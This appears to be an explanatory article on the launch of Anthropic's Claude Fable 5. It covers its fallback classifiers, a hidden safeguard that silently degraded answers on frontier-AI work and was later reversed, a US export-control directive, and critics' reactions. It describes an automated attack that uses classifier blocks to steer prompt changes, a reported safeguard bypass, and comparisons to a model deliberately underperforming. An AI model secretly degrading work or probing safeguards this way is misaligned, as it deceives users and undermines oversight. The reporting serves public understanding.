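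In September, though, Anthropic described the same improvement more narrowly, saying the classifiers fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that is right, total biology fallbacks must have fallen by less than 85%, because research requests were still going to Opus.

Anthropic continued to block dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that answered these requests. In the hypothetical 1,000 sessions, an 85% cut would reduce the 29 biology fallbacks to about four. Those four would probably come from researchers, who had the most to gain from the stronger model but whose access to it had hardly changed.

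### Access for life scientists

At launch, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers and companies could join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks" and use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The cybersecurity safeguards would stay on. Anthropic planned to start with a small number of people from a range of organisations.

The programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic, it gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Participants therefore get a looser filter, although Anthropic promised in the launch post that they would have none. The looser filter may be the better design, because vetting can establish that someone works for a real laboratory but cannot rule out a stolen login or a change of purpose. A filter still offers some protection if either happens.

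When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, twelve weeks after the original launch, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add partners in the US and abroad.

By mid-November, life scientists could apply through the programme for the newest restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a protein design test reported on the same page, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A model from the tier below had therefore overtaken Mythos 5.1, September's restricted model, on this task. As the Opus models get better at biology, fallback alone will protect less, and Anthropic will have to rely more on those models' own safeguards.

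## How did critics and the US government respond, and what did Anthropic change?

The third area the launch post lists is distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic said it had already found large-scale attempts to distill Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. A copy of Fable 5 might be nearly as capable, and its makers could release it without adequate safeguards.

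The harm in a distillation campaign comes from the total number of requests, so no single request needs to look dangerous. A request to solve an algebra problem step by step could come from a student, or it could be one of a million that a rival company sends. Fallback is a sensible way to limit the harm because it gives the copier a weaker model to learn from. But Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its best model, and the post contains no figures on the attempts Anthropic found or on how well the classifier works.

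Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released models, made a similar complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought Anthropic's claims about Chinese distillation included too few facts to be fully believable. He guessed that the copiers wanted the model's reasoning, the text it produces before an answer, and that a company could stop them completely only by making its model much less intelligent. He most harshly criticized a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic's launch post left out.

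### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic disclosed this safeguard on page 13 of the system card. The safeguard covered requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as work on software for the first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training across many machines, or AI chip design. Anthropic has since replaced the original text, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum essay from the day after the launch, reproduces it in full.

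Under the original design, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which adjusts the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights). It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

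As with distillation, Anthropic worried about helping developers with weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic was most worried about people who would ignore the ban.

Anthropic also said that recent models could accelerate their own development. Elsewhere in the card, it judged that Mythos 5 was well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. Both statements can be true, since a model can be very useful to a rival without doubling the rival's speed. But the second makes the danger look less urgent, and it is hard to see why that danger called for such an unusual measure.

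Anthropic promised in the launch post to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to Opus 4.8. Only the safeguard on AI development was hidden from users, though some coverage gave the impression that Anthropic had hidden all of Fable 5's fallbacks. The post did mislead by omission, as the forum essay complained, because anyone who read it without the system card would have concluded that Anthropic told users about every intervention.

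### What the critics objected to

Lambert's main objection was that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his own work, because Anthropic could weaken its answers in secret. He wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is "categorically misaligned", meaning that it does not serve the person using it. He expected the visible filters to frustrate people, but he thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them and consistent in its reasons.

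The forum essay took this further. Safety researchers worry that a model with hidden goals might pretend to help while deliberately doing a poor job, and they try to build tests that would catch it. Anthropic had set out to produce much the same behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic had published the policy and could switch it off, neither of which would be true of a model acting on its own. But a user who got a bad answer could not have told whether the model had made a mistake or done a poor job on purpose.

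Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's help without telling the user, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. He also thought it would do political damage, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted him as saying that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic's own wording made that argument easier to make, since a section heading in the system card calls the measure "competitive use safeguards".

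Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, thought the policy would defeat its own purpose. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading company stop using its top model for such work and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then, he said, stand still by definition. That holds only until someone else overtakes the leading company. His objection to the policy is stronger, because a company that says it fears the pace of AI development has more control over its own pace than over anyone else's.

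Critics also feared that the restrictions would keep academics from benchmarking Fable 5 or doing AI research in the public interest, Understanding AI reported. A benchmark score is only useful if the tester knows which system produced it. Testers can exclude answers affected by a visible fallback or count them separately, but if the fallback were hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether a low score reflected the model's real ability or the safeguard.

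It was also unclear what work the safeguard covered. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower. But according to the forum essay, many safety researchers work close to frontier model development, and the author's friends in the field were very reluctant to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard.

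Secrecy also undercut Anthropic's plan to launch with broad filters and narrow them later. Users can only report mistaken blocks they know about, and such reports led to much of the improvement in Anthropic's earlier filters, according to the forum essay. Anthropic could have checked its own records for mistakes, but without user reports it would have had less information and less pressure to act on it.

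### The apology and the switch to visible fallback

The technical case for secrecy is that a visible safeguard is easier to probe, so it takes longer to make robust. The forum essay explained how this works. The UK AI Security Institute had published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that repeatedly changes a prompt, using each block to work out what to try next. If the model instead gives a slightly worse answer, the attacker gets no clear signal and the search becomes much harder.

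This is a real advantage, but as the essay pointed out, the same argument would apply to cybersecurity, where Anthropic considered misuse more dangerous and still chose to tell users. Secrecy there would also harm defenders, because a company that asked Fable 5 to check its code and got a deliberately poor review might believe its software was safe. Commenters under the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would work against a well-resourced rival. One predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, since those developers had never seen the full-strength model do this work.

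Anthropic conceded on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said. From that week, the system would handle flagged requests about frontier model development as openly as requests caught by the other safeguards. This change prompted the 11 June revision of the system card.

Anthropic said users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. That fits the technical argument, because a filter that attackers can probe probably needs a wider safety margin. One person commented under the forum essay that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, a task that is not frontier development. The commenter thought Opus did the work well and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. In the revised section of the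 card, Anthropic still says that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it no longer includes the 0.03% estimate.

The change addressed the objection to secrecy but not to the restriction itself. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the visibility but said dropping the category altogether would be much better. Lambert, who had asked in his essay why Anthropic didn't simply use a visible classifier, praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. That seems right, because Anthropic had shown that it could weaken the model without telling users, who now have to take its word that it isn't doing so.

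### The government directive

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 became public. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world.

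Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, although the directive did not forbid it to serve Americans. It did so because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found the bypass and that the government regarded it as a way to get Mythos-level capabilities out of Fable 5. InfoQ (2026) quoted White House adviser David Sacks as saying the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible.

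Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the finding was narrow and involved no ability specific to Mythos-class models. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for bypasses this narrow, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

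The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's own evidence, and the company had a strong interest in restoring its product. If the comparison is correct, the bypass only got through requests that were probably harmless and had been blocked as a safety margin. That makes the bypass less serious but harder to explain, because outsiders see the model doing something Anthropic had said it would block. Anthropic had no published scale for rating such findings at the time and proposed one only when the models returned.

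Lawyers and politicians questioned whether the government had the power to issue the directive. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described it as an unprecedented use of export control law, which Lutnick had extended from transfers of technology to the use of a model. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Tech Policy Press called it debatable whether this rule covers a chatbot's users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed doubt that the possibility of a future answer from a model counts as a "release" of technology under the rules.

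On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department who would decide whether access could return and whether other AI developers would get similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the directive had not gone through a review by several agencies. He said the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

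### How the models returned

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. His letter cited "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the remaining controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API the next day, with the large cloud platforms to follow.

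Anthropic did change the safeguards first, by training the stricter cybersecurity classifier with the government. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the directive.

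The settlement covered more than the new classifier. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's final letter cited Anthropic's pledges to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to supply computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments continued work it was already doing.

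Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which the company had launched three weeks earlier without a licence. Anthropic did not get the legal process it had asked for, and its post on the models' return again called for regulation that treats all leading developers equally. The effects had already reached OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request and said it did not think this should become the long-term norm.

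### Verdicts on the launch

Most reviewers who judged Fable 5 as a tool liked it very much. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, wrote that it beat basically every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". *Confluence for 6.14.26* (2026) quoted the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called it the best publicly available model and said it could help him with things he had not bothered to ask earlier models about. Lambert, despite his anger, called the model a major technical achievement.

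Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised the model too but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He had joined Anthropic the month before, which is a reason to discount his praise and perhaps to give his criticism more weight. Understanding AI wrote that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, but considered Anthropic's caution understandable given what the model could do without them.

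The harshest criticism from people who work on AI safety was about how much power the launch showed Anthropic had. The forum essay, written by someone who knew many people at the company and thought well of them, tried to make the best case for the hidden safeguard. It still concluded that Anthropic had set a dangerous precedent and that a small group of people had decided overnight what everyone else could use the strongest public model for. Lambert concluded that researchers need open models they can inspect and modify themselves. Such models would address his worry about hidden changes, but they would remove the control over misuse that the classifiers exist to provide.

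By late July, Anthropic also offered users an alternative, Claude Opus 5, which addressed some but not all of the complaints about Fable, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On CursorBench, a test of programming ability, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. A programmer tired of Fable 5's filters could therefore switch to Opus 5 with very little loss of performance on this kind of work.
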